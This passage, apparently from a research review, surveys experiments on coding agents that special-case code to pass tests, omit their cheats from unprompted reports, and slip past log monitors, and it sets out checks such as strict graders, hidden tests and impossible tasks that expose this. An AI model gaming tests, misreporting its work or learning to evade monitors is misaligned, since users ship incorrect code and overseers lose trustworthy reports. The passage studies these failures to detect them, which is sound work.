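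Agents don't usually struggle for long before fitting their code to the tests. In Ghosh's experiment, 16 of 55 cheating agents wrote the special case before running any test, apparently because they had read the test file and seen the contradiction. The number of failed runs beforehand predicted cheating no better than chance.

### Checks that separate competence from grader fitting

The most direct check is to change the grader. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains four open models for 500 steps with a lenient grader and uses a strict grader only to audit the results. If the pass rate rises under both graders, the model is learning to solve problems, but if it rises only under the lenient one, the model is learning to satisfy that grader.

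The same comparison works for a single habit. Suppose rollouts with self-written tests pass the lenient grader 60% of the time and those without pass it 50% of the time, but both pass the strict grader 45% of the time. The tests would then help the agent satisfy the lenient grader without making its code more correct. To find out whether the grader caused the habit to grow, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with each grader, and compare how often each copy writes its own tests.

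Where a second grader would be too expensive, developers can hide some of the tests from the agent. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents visible tests for individual features, then runs hidden tests that combine those features. All the frontier agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their visible and hidden scores grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking. But combining features is harder than building them separately, so an honest agent with limited skill would also score lower on the hidden tests. A fairer comparison would use hidden tests of the same kind and difficulty as the visible ones.

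Impossible tasks avoid this ambiguity because an agent can pass them only by cheating. But an agent that can't program also scores zero, so researchers need its score on the unaltered tasks too. In Ghosh's experiment, Haiku 5.5 passed 57 of 60 ordinary tasks and only 2 of 120 impossible ones, so its low rate of cheating wasn't due to an inability to write code.

Another check is whether a failed test changes what the agent does next. An agent that tests only for show would make the same edits whether the test passed or failed. Researchers could save the agent's state just before it sees a test result, continue once from a pass and once from a failure, and compare the next edits. If the edits are the same, the result did not affect the patch at that point.

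A change in the agent's next edit shows that it uses the test result, but not for what purpose. If the test is correct, an agent trying to write working code and one trying only to pass will both keep editing until it passes. Their behavior differs when the test is wrong. A competent agent should then leave correct code alone and report the faulty test, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in all 84 of Vaid's cases in which it had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. The experiment therefore needs both failures caused by faulty code and failures caused by faulty tests.

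Finally, one can compare the agent's report with its log. All 55 cheating agents in Ghosh's experiment admitted the special case when asked for a final report. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 cases. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the three models that cheated recognised the conflict 95% of the time in their reasoning but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time. An honest report lets the user reject the incorrect code, whereas without one, a true statement that all tests pass can mislead them.

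Automatic checks of the logs are useful but can miss cases. A language model reading the logs caught all 55 of Ghosh's cases, while fixed rules caught 27. On the more complex SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught only 42% to 65% of cases. In one case, the monitor accepted an agent's claim that it had broken the specification to preserve backward compatibility.

Developers could add such monitors to the reward, but an agent might then learn to write more convincing explanations. METR sees it as a good sign that OpenAI avoids training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. If a later model appeared to cheat much less, that alone would not reassure METR, since the model might have learned to avoid detection.
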